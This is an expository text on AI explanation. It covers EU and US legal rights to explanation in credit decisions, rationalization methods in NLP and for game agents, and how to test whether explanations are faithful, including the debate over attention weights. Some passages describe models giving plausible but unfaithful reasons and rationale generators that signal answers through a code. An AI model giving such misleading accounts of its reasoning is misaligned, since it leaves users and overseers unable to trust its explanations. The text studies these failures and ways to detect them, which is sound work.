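EU data protection law deals with this situation directly. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union, concerns the Austrian who was refused a €10-a-month phone contract. The credit assessment firm had told her that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". According to the court in Vienna that referred the case, the information she received, including a score, suggested that her credit standing was very good. The actual profile had rated her as not creditworthy. The explanation she received was short and readable, but it did not fit the refusal.

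The court in Vienna appointed an expert to say what the firm should disclose. The expert's list included

- the personal data that went into each factor;
- the mathematical formula;
- the value that the firm gave the customer on each factor;
- the intervals within which different data received the same value.

The expert also wanted a list of scores the firm calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so she could check the information. An auditor would find all this useful.

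The Court of Justice instead began with the purpose of the right. A person subject to a fully automated decision may give her view of it and contest it, and she can't do either properly without understanding the reasons. The court concluded that she is entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to reach the result. Neither a bare formula nor a detailed description of every step would be acceptable, because neither would be concise and intelligible. The firm also can't refuse on the grounds that its calculations are too complicated to explain.

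This is close to the pragmatists' view, since the court based the content of the explanation on how the customer would use it. The counterfactual explanation the court suggested also answers Miller's contrastive question. But the words "actually applied" limit how far the firm may adapt its answer. The firm must explain how it reached the unfavorable profile, and she may also ask about the reasons for any difference between that profile and the score it sent her.

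The court held that EU law does not allow Austria's rule, which generally denied access where trade secrets were at stake. A firm that believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data must instead give the information to the supervisory authority or a court, which decides how much the customer may see. An authority may thus examine the full details while the customer receives a shorter explanation. This resembles Herman's proposal to build an accurate description first and simplify it afterwards, so that somebody can compare the two.

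The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, contains another right to an explanation. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, the right covers decisions that an organization bases on the output of certain high-risk systems. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can then ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The Austrian customer's right applied because the decision was solely automated, but Article 86 could also help an applicant whose loan officer read the network's score before deciding. To describe the score's role, the bank would have to say how much weight the officer gave it, which nobody could learn from the network's parameters.

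Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. This is one reason its practical effect will probably be limited, according to an opinion article from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research program. BEUC, a European consumer group that campaigned for Article 86, insists in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. The Court of Justice found that purpose in the GDPR, but the text of Article 86 does not state it.

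It is not entirely clear when people can start using this right. In a consumer manual, Austria's Sozialministerium (2025) gave the date as 2 August 2026, which European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) still lists as the general date of application. In July 2026, however, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the act's rules that classify many systems as high-risk, and the main duties attached to them, to 2 December 2027. The National Law Review counts credit assessment among the uses affected. The amendment did not postpone Article 86 itself, so the right seems to have applied since August 2026. But the right depends on a classification that doesn't apply yet, so a refused borrower may have trouble relying on it before December 2027.

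The amended act covers high-risk systems already in use before the new date only if their design changes significantly afterwards, although public authorities must make theirs comply by August 2030. Read literally, this would let a private bank keep using its present network unchanged and never owe anyone an Article 86 explanation of it.

In the United States, a lender that refuses credit must send the applicant an adverse-action notice with its reasons, which is meant to make lending more transparent and protect applicants against discrimination. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, required creditors to disclose the "principal reasons" and to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored" (quoted in Broniatowski, 2021). Under this wording, a lender may select among its reasons, as Miller says people do anyway, but may not replace an awkward reason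 with a more acceptable one.

Such a notice might contain description (d), "Your debt is too high for your income", but the bank would first have to check that the network had used debt and income in that way. The quoted wording also requires factors, not amounts, so an American applicant might learn only that debt was the problem, while a European who received the kind of statement the Court of Justice suggested would learn that €16,000 less debt would have been enough.

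### Approval and persuasion

The main objection to the pragmatists is that an explanation fitted to its audience may become one the audience merely likes. Herman raised this concern about scoring explanations by people's reactions, and Miller's survey strengthens it. If cognitive biases affect which causes people pick out and accept, a method that developers tune for approval will tend to reproduce those biases.

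Suppose the bank tests two letters on refused applicants. In the first it gives their debt as the reason, and in the second it adds, correctly, that their postcode also counted against them. The applicants rate the first letter as clearer and fairer, so the bank adopts it. By following their preferences, the bank has hidden the fact they would most want to dispute.

A pragmatist can reply that an explanation may please people without serving their purpose. An applicant who wants the loan needs to know what would change the bank's decision. If the applicant pays off €16,000 and the bank refuses again, the letter was a bad explanation, however highly people rated it. Miller offers contrast and selection as ways to choose among the real causes, and never says that a false explanation is acceptable because people like it. Páez accepts some falsehoods, but wants them to help people discover facts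 about the model that they could not discover otherwise. On this view, researchers should use experiments to measure what people can do with an explanation, and give less weight to how satisfied people say they are.

This reply works well when a false explanation eventually fails the person who relies on it. The Austrian customer had reason to be suspicious because a very good score did not fit with a refusal. The postcode case is harder because an applicant who reads the letter about debt might pay some of it off, apply again and get the loan. The letter would then have fully served the applicant's purpose, and the applicant would never learn about the postcode.

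Nyrup and Robinson's framework is useful here because it makes disagreements about purpose explicit. The bank wants fewer complaints, the applicant wants a loan and a regulator wants to find discrimination. But listing these purposes does not settle which should take priority, and the applicant cannot ask about a factor that nobody has mentioned. A pragmatist who wants to rule out the first letter therefore needs somebody else, such as a regulator or a court, to ask about the postcode and to have enough access to the network to check the answer.

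## Rationalization as explanation in words

In *Rationalization for Explainable NLP*, a survey of language-processing research, Gurrapu, Kulkarni and colleagues (2023) argue that the main reason for rationalization is that anyone can read a justification in natural language, while methods such as LIME and SHAP require specialized knowledge. They distinguish extractive rationales, which consist of words from the input, from free-text rationales, which a model writes in new words. In *Rationalization*, Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues (2017) use the word differently, to mean that a machine explains its behavior as a person would have explained the same behavior.

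Ordinary readers can understand any of these without training. How much they learn about the model depends on how each method connects the words to the decision.

### Choosing words from the input

Gurrapu and colleagues trace rationalization in language processing to Zaidan and colleagues, who in 2007 used rationales from human annotators mainly to make a text classifier more accurate. In *Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (2016), Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola wanted explanations, and they trained a model to select rationales without showing it any examples.

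Their main test used beer reviews from a website. Its users write a text, about 145 words long on average, and award up to five stars for appearance, smell, palate and other aspects. The model predicts the stars from the text, using two networks that learn together:

- the generator reads the whole review, gives each word a probability of selection, and draws a selection;
- the encoder sees only the selected words and predicts the rating from them.

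For a review x with the true rating y, the cost of a selection z is

cost = ‖enc(z, x) − y‖² + λ₁‖z‖ + λ₂ Σ |z_t − z_{t−1}|.

The first term is the squared error of the encoder's prediction. In the second, ‖z‖ is the number of selected words. In the third, z_t is 1 if the selection includes word t and 0 if not, so the sum counts how often the selection starts or stops. Five neighboring words from the middle of a review add 2 to this sum, and five scattered words add 10. The loss is therefore lowest for a few short phrases that are enough to predict the rating. A review of 145 words has 2¹⁴⁵ possible selections, far too many to evaluate, so training samples a few and adjusts the generator to make selections with a low loss more likely.

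For one review, the rationale for a high appearance rating was "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color". Lei and colleagues tested the rationales on 994 reviews in which people had labeled each sentence with the aspect it describes. They counted a selected word as correct if it came from a sentence about the aspect being rated.

| Method | Appearance | Smell | Palate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine, a simpler classifier | 38.3% | 21.6% | 24.9% |
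| Attention model, which gives every word a weight | 80.6% | 88.4% | 65.3% |
| Generator that selects each word independently | 94.8% | 93.8% | 79.3% |
| Generator that takes its earlier selections into account | 96.3% | 95.1% | 80.2% |

The selections were short, at 13 or 14 percent of the words for appearance and 7 percent for each of the other two aspects. These are good results, but they show only that the generator selected words from the right sentences. Selecting "a" from a sentence about color counts as much as selecting "pleasant". The evidence that the model relies on the selected words comes from its design, because the encoder receives no other words.

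Lei and colleagues could control the length of a rationale only indirectly, by adjusting λ₁. In *Interpretable Neural Predictions with Differentiable Binary Variables*, Bastings, Aziz and Titov (2019) developed a version that lets designers specify what share of the text the model should select.

### Passing the answer in code

Although the encoder depends on the selected words, their meaning may not affect its prediction. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (Yu, Chang and colleagues, 2019) describes a generator that has already classified a review as positive or negative. It could select only the first word of every negative review and only the last word of every positive one. The second network, called the predictor, would learn to infer the generator's classification from the word's position. The rationale would be as short as possible and sufficient for a perfect prediction, but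 it would explain nothing. The generator could also select full stops for one class and commas for the other.

Their remedy is a third network, the complement predictor, which tries to predict the answer from the words that the generator left out. In the example, almost the entire review is left over, so the third network would do well and expose the trick. During training, the generator pays a penalty of

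max(L_p − L_c + h, 0),

where L_p is the predictor's error, L_c is the complement predictor's error, and h is a margin. The penalty disappears only when the leftover words are worse for prediction than the rationale by at least h. The generator then has a reason to include every informative word it can within the length limit.

Yu and colleagues tested this on beer reviews with positive or negative labels, allowing the generator to highlight 10 percent of the words. They also built an "introspective" generator, which first predicts the label from the full text and then selects words to fit it. Predicting the label first makes it easier for the generator to encode that label in its choice of words.

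| Model | Correct labels | Highlighted words in the right sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Lei and colleagues' design | 82.1% | 86.1% |
| The same with a complement predictor | 83.5% | 86.5% |
| Introspective generator | 87.1% | 68.4% |
| Introspective generator with a complement predictor | 86.2% | 85.7% |

A classifier given the full text got 87.6 percent of the labels right. The introspective generator alone was nearly as accurate but highlighted much worse words, as one would expect if it was using a code. Adding the third network lowered accuracy by about one percentage point and restored the highlighting almost to the level of the original design.

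The third network made only a small difference to the original design in this test. Yu and colleagues note that coding is also less likely when a model predicts fractional ratings, as in Lei and colleagues' 2016 experiment, than when it chooses between two labels. The 2016 results therefore probably didn't come from a code, though that remains possible.

The remedy is also incomplete. On a harder version of the task, which used only the sentences about appearance, much of the relevant information stayed outside the rationale. A network could still guess the label from the words the introspective generator left out 73.6 percent of the time, down from 85.8 percent without the remedy. Guessing without any words would have succeeded about half the time.

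Even a genuine selection doesn't show why the generator chose those words or how the second network got from them to a rating. *Advancing Fairness in Natural Language Processing* (2024) adds that such rationales explain single cases but not how a model predicts a whole class, and that the method requires training a new model. A bank that already uses a network to assess applicants' letters could not apply the method to that network and would have to replace it with one that selects words and then predicts from them.

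### Reasons in new words

For some questions, no part of the input adequately explains the answer. One question in a commonsense test is what people are trying to do when they eat a hamburger with friends, and the correct choice is "have fun". Someone explained this answer by writing "Usually a hamburger with friends indicates a good time", which is not stated in the question. Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith argue in *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales* (2020) that tasks like this need free-text rationales to supply the missing knowledge or reasoning step.

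Researchers trained early free-text systems on explanations written by people. The largest collection, *e-SNLI* (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018), covers about 570,000 pairs of sentences. The task is to decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. For example, "A man in an orange vest leans over a pickup truck" implies "A man is touching a truck". More than 6,000 paid workers saw pairs with their correct labels, and for each pair they highlighted the important words and wrote an explanation. For the truck example, the explanation was that leaning over the truck implies touching it. In a sample of 1,000 explanations, Camburu and colleagues found an error rate of 9.6 percent.

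They saw explanations partly as a defense against shortcuts. A network that reads only the second sentence can often guess the label, because words such as "nobody" and "sleeping" occur mostly in contradictions. On 100 test examples, such a network gave 66 correct labels but only about seven correct explanations. So a model that relies entirely on these shortcuts will probably give bad explanations. A good explanation doesn't prove that a model avoided shortcuts, though, since it might choose the label by a shortcut and still use both sentences to write the explanation.

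In *Explain Yourself! Leveraging Language Models for Commonsense Reasoning*, Rajani, McCann and colleagues (2019) collected similar explanations for the multiple-choice test with the hamburger question and trained GPT, an early OpenAI language model, to imitate them. Here too, the people who wrote the explanations knew the correct answer.

The people who wrote these explanations knew nothing about the models. Their explanations are evidence of what people consider good reasons. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (Madsen et al., 2021) concludes that a system trained on them learns about human thought processes, not about the logic of the model it is supposed to explain. If the bank trained a language model on its loan officers' reasons, the language model would learn to write "Your debt is too high for your income" in cases where an officer would have written it, even if the bank's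 network had refused the applicant because of a postcode.

### Before, with or after the answer

A model can write its explanation before it answers, after it answers, or as part of the same output. An explanation can influence the answer only if it comes first. Camburu and colleagues compared two arrangements. In one, a network predicted the label and then wrote an explanation for it. In the other, one network wrote an explanation and a second network chose the label from the explanation alone.

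| Arrangement | Correct labels | Correct explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Label only | 84.0% | none written |
| Label, then explanation | 84.0% | 34.7% |
| Explanation, then label | 81.6% | 49.8% |
| Explanation, then label, with attention to individual words | 81.7% | 64.3% |

The models that explained before choosing a label gave slightly less accurate labels but much better explanations than the model that chose a label first. The order may not be the whole cause, because Camburu and colleagues tuned the label-first model for accurate labels and the explanation-first models for good explanations. They also graded explanations for only 100 test examples, and for the label-first model they counted only the 80 it had labeled correctly.

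Camburu and colleagues consider the explanation-first arrangement better evidence that a correct label rests on the right reasons. The second network depends entirely on the explanation, but it could rely on the phrasing instead of the argument. Workers often wrote "Just because … doesn't mean …" for pairs in which neither relation held. Camburu and colleagues removed the emptiest explanations of this kind, yet a network still identified the label from a human explanation alone 96.8 percent of the time. Some of that success may come from wording that reveals the label, much as a selected comma could reveal it in an extractive rationale.

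Rajani and colleagues call an explanation "rationalization" if the model writes it after the answer and "reasoning" if the model writes it before. For reasoning, GPT wrote an explanation from the question and the choices, and a separate classifier then received that explanation along with the question. The explanations raised the classifier's accuracy on development questions from 63.8 to 72.6 percent, but lowered it from 56.7 to 55.7 percent on a later version of the test with five choices instead of three.

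The classifier clearly used the explanations it read, because its accuracy fell from 60 to 30 percent when Rajani and colleagues rewrote 50 explanations to be misleading. This is evidence that an explanation written before the answer can influence the answer, but it doesn't show how GPT came to write the explanation.

Telling GPT the answer first made little difference to its explanations. One question asked where somebody had put the food for a long hike, and the answer was "backpack". Without the answer, GPT wrote "a backpack is a place to store food and supplies". With it, GPT wrote "a backpack is used to carry food and supplies". People who saw only an explanation, without the question, picked the matching answer 42 percent of the time for both versions. With human explanations they picked it 52 percent of the time, and guessing among three choices would give about 33 percent. Madsen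 and colleagues see the similarity as a reason to doubt that an explanation written after the answer describes how the classifier reached it. The answer is the explanation's only connection to the classifier, and GPT may not have relied even on that.

Wiegreffe and colleagues used T5, a language model with 220 million parameters, to study having one model produce both the answer and the rationale. They compared this with a pipeline, in which one model writes a rationale and a second must answer from the rationale and the list of choices. The pipeline seems more trustworthy because the answer has to come from the rationale, but it had two weaknesses.

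The first model has to explain an answer that has not been chosen yet. On the three-choice version of the test, a second model could pick the correct answer 53.5 percent of the time from the pipeline's rationales, 62.0 percent from the joint model's, and 84.8 percent from human ones. The rationale alone may also contain too little information to choose an answer. For example, "Usually a hamburger with friends indicates a good time" makes sense as a reply to its question but is an odd basis for choosing an answer without it. With human rationales, also giving the second model the question raised its accuracy from 84.8 to 90.4 percent on the three-choice version and from 68.6 to 80.8 percent on the five-choice version.

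The joint model's rationales were better than the pipeline's but not good. On the commonsense test, a model given the question and the joint model's rationale scored about 6 percentage points lower than a model given only the question. Human rationales improved accuracy by about 20 points.

A joint model could also learn to answer and to explain as two unrelated skills, so Wiegreffe and colleagues tested whether the two outputs were connected. In one test, they added increasing amounts of random noise to the model's internal representation of the question. If a single process produces both outputs, the answer and the rationale should fail at about the same level of noise, and they did. In the other, they hid the words that most affected the answer and retrained the model, which damaged the rationales more than hiding random words did. Hiding the words that most affected the rationale likewise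 damaged the answers.

Wiegreffe and colleagues describe both tests as necessary for an accurate explanation but not sufficient. The noise test seems weaker, because enough noise will ruin anything a model writes. At the noise level where the answers failed, one explanation was "a hamburger is a hamburger". The test with hidden words is more specific, but it shows only that the answer and the explanation depend on some of the same words. A model could choose "have fun" because it often occurs with "friends", and then write a sentence about good times. It would pass the test even though the sentence doesn't describe how it chose the answer.

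*NILE* (Kumar and Talukdar, 2020) tries to avoid the pipeline's first weakness while still generating explanations before the decision. It generates an explanation supporting each possible label, and a second model then uses these explanations to choose a label.

### Speaking as a human player would

Ehsan and colleagues work with agents, programs that choose one action after another. The true reason for an agent's move may be that "the action had the highest Q value given this state", where a Q value is the agent's estimate of future reward. Few people could use such an explanation while working alongside a robot. "AI rationalization" produces the explanation that a person controlling the robot would most likely have given. Ehsan and colleagues say this may not reflect the agent's real decision process. They accept the loss of accuracy in exchange for speed, rapport and easy understanding,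 and suggest adding other methods when someone needs a more accurate account.

Ehsan and colleagues tested the idea on *Frogger*, an arcade game in which a frog has to cross a busy road and then a river on floating logs. Twelve people played it while thinking aloud, and afterwards matched their remarks to their moves. The researchers used the resulting 225 annotated actions to write a grammar, a set of rules that generates a suitable sentence for any situation and move. They then trained a neural network to translate a move and the positions before and after it into one of these sentences.

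They tested the network on situations held out of its training. They counted a sentence as correct if it most resembled the grammar rule that had produced the reference sentence.

| Map | Network | Always using the most common rule | Random sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% obstacles | 77.7% | 16.8% | 0% |
| 50% obstacles | 68.7% | 20.4% | 0% |
| 75% obstacles | 80.0% | 17.8% | 0% |

The network had learned when a given remark is appropriate, according to rules based on what human players say. Its accuracy score did not depend on the agent's reasons, and would have been the same for any agent that made those moves, whether it had planned them or chosen them at random.

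In a second study, 53 adults imagined living inside a protective dome and depending on robots to fetch their food. They watched videos of three robots that behaved identically. One gave rationalizations, another only announced its moves ("I will move right"), and the third displayed numbers. Participants ranked the rationalizing robot significantly higher for satisfaction than either of the others, and one participant wrote that it "felt like a friend rather than a robot".

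This supports the claim that people like rationalizations, though the alternatives were easy to beat, since neither gave a reason in words. It doesn't show that the participants understood the robot better, because nobody asked them to predict what it would do next. The remark about friendship may even be a warning, since *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior* (2022) suggests that natural-language explanations may strengthen people's tendency to think of a system as human.

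*Automated Rationale Generation* (Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues, 2019) replaced the term "rationalization" with "rationale generation", partly because the older word can suggest making excuses. Its network learned from players' own words instead of sentences from a grammar. One version received only a 7 × 7 window around the frog, and another received the whole board. For the same move to the right, the first version's rationale was that there were cars to the left and in front, and the second's was that the frog wanted to be "more centered" to have more time to react.

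Both reasons may be sensible, but they differed because the two versions of the explaining network received different amounts of the board as input. Ehsan and colleagues had found that an agent could learn to play well with only a limited window of the board. The version that received the whole board could give a distant log as the reason for such an agent's move, even though the agent had no information about that log.

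### What people do when they explain themselves

Madsen and colleagues call the technical term "rationalization" a misnomer because rationalizations in the everyday sense can give false reasons. Ehsan and colleagues, by contrast, based their method on the everyday practice. They argue that people sometimes lack full conscious access to their reasons and make up a plausible explanation when pressed, and that listeners still accept this explanation as giving some insight into the speaker's mind.

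The classic source for this view of people is *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977), which reviews evidence that people may have little or no direct introspective access to their higher mental processes. People are sometimes unaware that something influenced their response, or even that they responded. According to Nisbett and Wilson, when people report on such a process, they rely on their theories about what would plausibly cause the response. Such a report can still be correct if the plausible cause happens to be the real one.

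Psychologists have not settled how far this goes. *Sampling Normal and Schizophrenic Inner Experience* (Hurlburt, 1990) describes a polarized debate between Nisbett and Wilson and Ericsson and Simon over the validity of verbal reports. *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2006) calls the legacy of Nisbett and Wilson's article mixed, because it is cited very often but no experimental program was continuing its work. Wilson and Dunn's review *Self-Knowledge* still holds that much of the mind is inaccessible to consciousness.

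If Nisbett and Wilson are right, the players whose explanations trained the *Frogger* network may have been guessing at their own reasons. The network then applies what they said to an agent's moves rather than their own. The comparison with people also supports AI rationalization less than it may seem to. A human listener has a mind similar to the speaker's, so a reason that sounds plausible has a fair chance of being right. Ehsan and colleagues chose *Frogger* partly because standard learning algorithms don't learn to play it as people do. A reason that is plausible for a person is therefore weaker evidence about the agent.

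### Where rationalization belongs

Gurrapu and colleagues place rationalization inside explainability in the nested scheme. They adopt Gilpin and colleagues' definition of explainability and state that rationalization lets models be both interpretable and complete. They say a rationale presents the input features that influenced the prediction, so readers can see how the model decided.

The claim about interpretability is mostly sound, although extractive rationales can be hard to read. One model that Yu and colleagues tested selected little more than "looks", "no" and "no" from a review that compared a beer to swamp water. The claim about completeness is circular. Gurrapu and colleagues define rationalization as justifying an output, but as Miller noted, a justification need not describe how the model reached that output. A rationale is guaranteed by design to present the features that influenced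 the prediction only if the predictor receives only the rationale, as in Lei and colleagues' model. For free-text rationales, this has to be demonstrated. Gurrapu and colleagues similarly warn that the usual methods for generating radiology reports guarantee that a report will look natural, but not that its anatomy is correct.

In their definition, Ehsan and colleagues explicitly do not claim that a rationalization represents the agent's process. Gilpin and colleagues are also cautious about systems that write "because" sentences, noting that one such system generates its highly readable explanations from the network's decision, after the network has made it. An explanation produced afterwards can still be accurate, but it played no part in the decision, so its accuracy needs separate evidence.

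The completeness of an explanation also depends on how well it helps people predict the model's answers in other cases. The explanation "A backpack is used to carry food and supplies" may help a reader understand one answer, but it hardly helps them predict what the model would answer about a suitcase.

Other surveys classify the same methods differently. *Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2021) groups extracted and generated explanations together as methods of interpretation, and describes them as trained jointly with the main model. Madsen and colleagues treat rationalization as post-hoc and leave out models that generate explanations as part of answering.

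A better approach is to treat rationalization as a format, where a rationale is a reason given in words, whether or not it is accurate. Researchers then have to look at how each system connects the words to the output.

| Method | What connects the rationale to the output | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Extractive selection (Lei and colleagues) | The encoder reads only the selected words | Whether the words matter for their meaning or as a code |
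| Explanation first, then a label from it alone (Camburu and colleagues) | The second network reads only the explanation | Whether it follows the argument or the phrasing |
| Explanation first, then an answer from it and the question (Rajani and colleagues) | The explanation can change the answer | How much it did so in a given case |
| Answer and rationale from one model (Wiegreffe and colleagues) | Both depend on some of the same words | Whether the rationale describes how the model used them |
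| Explanation after the answer (Rajani and colleagues) | The explaining model receives the answer | Whether it reflects anything else about the answering model |
| AI rationalization (Ehsan and colleagues) | The network receives the position and the move | The agent's reasons, which the method doesn't try to report |

The label "rationalization" no longer implies anything about quality, and one objection is that this makes the category very thin. That seems acceptable, since a label for such sentences can't show whether they are accurate. "Your debt is too high for your income" reads the same whatever it was based on.

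A rationale in words can also be fairly complete. A counterfactual explanation, such as "With €16,000 less debt, the bank would have granted the loan", is just as easy to read, and the bank can check it by rerunning its model with the lower debt.

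## Must an explanation reflect the model's real reasoning?

The bank can easily test a counterfactual explanation, but it has no simple way to check whether "Your debt is too high for your income" describes how the network reached the refusal. The positions first differ on whether an explanation has to be faithful, meaning that it accurately reflects the process that produced the output. Rudin and the researchers who trace circuits want explanations to match what the model does. Páez tolerates some falsehoods, and Ehsan and colleagues don't claim that a rationalization reflects the agent's decision process. A further question is whether anyone can test for faithfulness.

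### Convincing and accurate

Faithfulness is easy to confuse with plausibility, which is how convincing people find an explanation. Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch (2024), in *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP*, use two extreme cases to distinguish them. A copy of all the model's weights, like printout (a), would be perfectly faithful but would convince nobody. If researchers instead asked people which features they would rely on themselves, and presented the answer as an explanation of the model, people would find it perfectly plausible even though it had nothing to do with the model. Lyu and colleagues hold that an unfaithful account doesn't meet the definition of an explanation.

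Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, complain that many researchers confuse plausibility with faithfulness or don't say which one they are measuring. They imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge believes gives the model's reasons. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may then be the worst case, because nothing about it would make the judge suspicious.

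They also warn against measuring faithfulness by how well people perform with an explanation. In their invented example, a system displays a heat-map that highlights the words supposedly important to the model's answer. It actually highlights random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when the answer is wrong. Suppose the model labels 100 reviews as positive or negative and gets 80 right. A user who accepts the label when content words are highlighted, and reverses it when punctuation is, will get all 100 right. Yet the heat-maps don't show which words influenced the model, because the highlights were picked at random.

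Building this system would require already knowing the right answers. But Jacovi and Goldberg point out that any correlation between how good the explanations look and how often the model is right will improve users' results. For example, a system whose explanations are muddled whenever the model is unsure would help its users.

Jacovi and Goldberg want tests of faithfulness to exclude human ratings, because people who could tell whether an explanation is faithful would already understand the model and wouldn't need the explanation. They also want these tests to exclude the correct answers, because a method should be able to explain a model's mistakes too.

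Even a perfectly faithful explanation has limited value. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) compares two situations in which a scientist has a reliable model and a faithful explanation of it. The model matches the real structure of the phenomenon in only one of them. The scientist has equally good grounds for belief in both, so a true belief about that structure would be luck.

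### Three assumptions behind the tests

Jacovi and Goldberg found no agreed formal definition of faithfulness. Researchers instead test for properties they think a faithful explanation should have. Jacovi and Goldberg trace these tests to three assumptions, which they describe without endorsing.

The *model assumption* is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. Under this assumption, an explanation method is unfaithful if it explains two models differently even though they make the same decisions. An explanation that can make its own decisions, such as surrogate (c), is also unfaithful if those decisions differ from the model's, which is the reason for measuring fidelity.

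This assumption is safe in only one direction. Models that go through the same steps will give the same outputs, at least if chance plays no part. Surrogate (c) disagrees with the network on eight applicants in 100, so it can't be following the network's procedure. But different steps can also lead to the same outputs. Lyu and colleagues mention sorting algorithms as an example. One program might sort a list by repeatedly picking out the smallest remaining number, and another by swapping neighbors, and both would end with the same list. High fidelity therefore doesn't show that a surrogate reasons like the network, and the test that compares two models has the same weakness. Lyu and colleagues prefer a check that assumes less, in which researchers replace the model's weights with random numbers. If the explanation stays the same, it can't have depended on what the model had learned.

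The *prediction assumption* is that, on similar inputs, a model makes similar decisions if and only if its reasoning is similar. An explanation should therefore change little when a small change to the input hardly affects the output. If the bank's network refuses two applicants who differ only by €10 in income, a method that attributes one refusal to debt and the other to job history would fail this test.

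Lyu and colleagues doubt that a faithful explanation must stay stable when the input changes slightly. They describe two photographs of cats that differ only in the length of the fur. A model could in theory recognize one cat by its body shape and the other by its ears, so an unstable explanation may be an accurate account of an unstable model. The test is also hard to apply to text, because people can't change a word imperceptibly as they can a pixel. Lyu and colleagues advise against using stability to measure faithfulness, although they think stable explanations are easier to understand.

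The *linearity assumption* is that some parts of the input matter more than others, and that each part contributes independently. If it holds, a heat-map can be faithful, and researchers can test one by deleting the highlighted words and checking whether the prediction changes. The assumption fails when words overlap in meaning. If a review calls a film both "dreadful" and "unwatchable", a model may still label it negative if either one is deleted, so neither word would seem to matter.

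Deleting words can also leave a text unlike anything in the model's training data, which may be enough to lower the model's confidence. A test called ROAR addresses this problem for images by also removing the highlighted parts from the training images and training a new model on the result. Lyu and colleagues report that such models still classified images fairly well with 90 percent of the input removed. Some of the drop in earlier tests may therefore have occurred because the altered images were unfamiliar to the model. But ROAR tests the new model rather than the one being explained.

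### Removing the rationale, and keeping nothing else

The most widely used removal tests come from DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven datasets in which people have marked the words that support each answer. Let x be a text, r an extractive rationale, and m(x)ⱼ the probability that the model gives to class j, the class it chose for the full text. Then

comprehensiveness = m(x)ⱼ − m(x \ r)ⱼ

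sufficiency = m(x)ⱼ − m(r)ⱼ

where x \ r is the text without the rationale. Comprehensiveness is the confidence that the model loses when the rationale is missing, so a high score is good. Sufficiency is the confidence it loses when it sees only the rationale. In spite of the name, a low score is good.

Suppose a model gives a film review a probability of 0.90 of being positive. Without the rationale the probability is 0.35, and on the rationale alone it is 0.85. Then

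comprehensiveness = 0.90 − 0.35 = 0.55

sufficiency = 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05

Both results support the rationale. The model loses most of its confidence without these words and keeps nearly all of it with only these words. A negative comprehensiveness score would mean that removing the supposed reason for the answer made the model more confident.

The scores mean little unless researchers control the length of the rationale. A rationale containing the whole review has a perfect sufficiency of zero, and removing it leaves the model with no input. For methods that score every word instead of selecting a few, DeYoung and colleagues average the results over the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 percent of words, and they report the same figures for words ranked at random.

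DeYoung and colleagues don't apply the two scores to models like Lei and colleagues', in which a second network reads only the selected words, because they regard such models as faithful by construction. Jacovi and Goldberg would want this tested too, because a generator can signal the answer through its choice of commas or full stops. DeYoung and colleagues say that how to measure faithfulness is an open question, and they offer their scores as a starting point.

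### The dispute over attention

Researchers' most public argument about faithfulness was over attention weights. Recurrent networks, then common in language processing, read a text in order and store a list of numbers, hₜ, for each word position t. An attention component gives each position a weight αₜ, with the weights adding to 1, and the network predicts from the weighted sum Σ αₜhₜ. Many papers displayed these weights as a heat map, as if the words with the highest weights were responsible for the output.

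Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested this idea in two ways. First, they compared attention with other measures of a word's importance. One was the gradient, which is how strongly the output responds to a tiny change in the word's representation. Another was how much the output changed when they left the word out. On film reviews, the rank correlation between attention and gradients averaged about 0.44, where 1 would be perfect agreement, and the correlation with leaving words out was 0.34. In a simpler model that processed each word without its neighbors, the correlation with gradients rose to about 0.67. DeYoung and colleagues suggest that the difference likely arises because a recurrent network mixes information from the surrounding words into each position, so a high weight on the position of "waste" isn't simply a high weight on that word.

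Jain and Wallace then changed the attention weights and left the rest of the network alone. Shuffling the weights at random often made little difference to the output. They also searched for the weights that differed most from the originals while changing the output by no more than 0.01. In a review that called a film a "waste of time", the original weights emphasized "waste" and the alternative weights emphasized "was". With either set, the network's output was 0.01, which is clearly negative. However, when a network predicted from hospital notes that a patient had diabetes, changing the weights did change the prediction, perhaps because a few words in such notes are very strong evidence.

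Jain and Wallace concluded that nobody should treat standard attention weights as explanations. But they conceded that gradients are not a ground truth either, and that the network might be unlikely to produce the alternative weights on its own.

In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) accepted the correlations Jain and Wallace had reported but criticized their experiments with altered weights. A network learns to compute its attention weights together with everything else, but Jain and Wallace set them from outside, separately for each text. An average film review had 179 words, so they could adjust 179 numbers to reproduce a single output, and it was no surprise that they succeeded. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that people use attention as one possible explanation rather than the only one, so the existence of another doesn't make it false.

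They began their own experiments by checking whether attention mattered at all. When they forced the network to give every word the same weight, its F1 score on one news-sorting task fell only from 0.964 to 0.960. They dropped this task and a similar one, since attention can hardly explain predictions the network can make without it. On the diabetes task, the score fell from 0.775 to 0.706.

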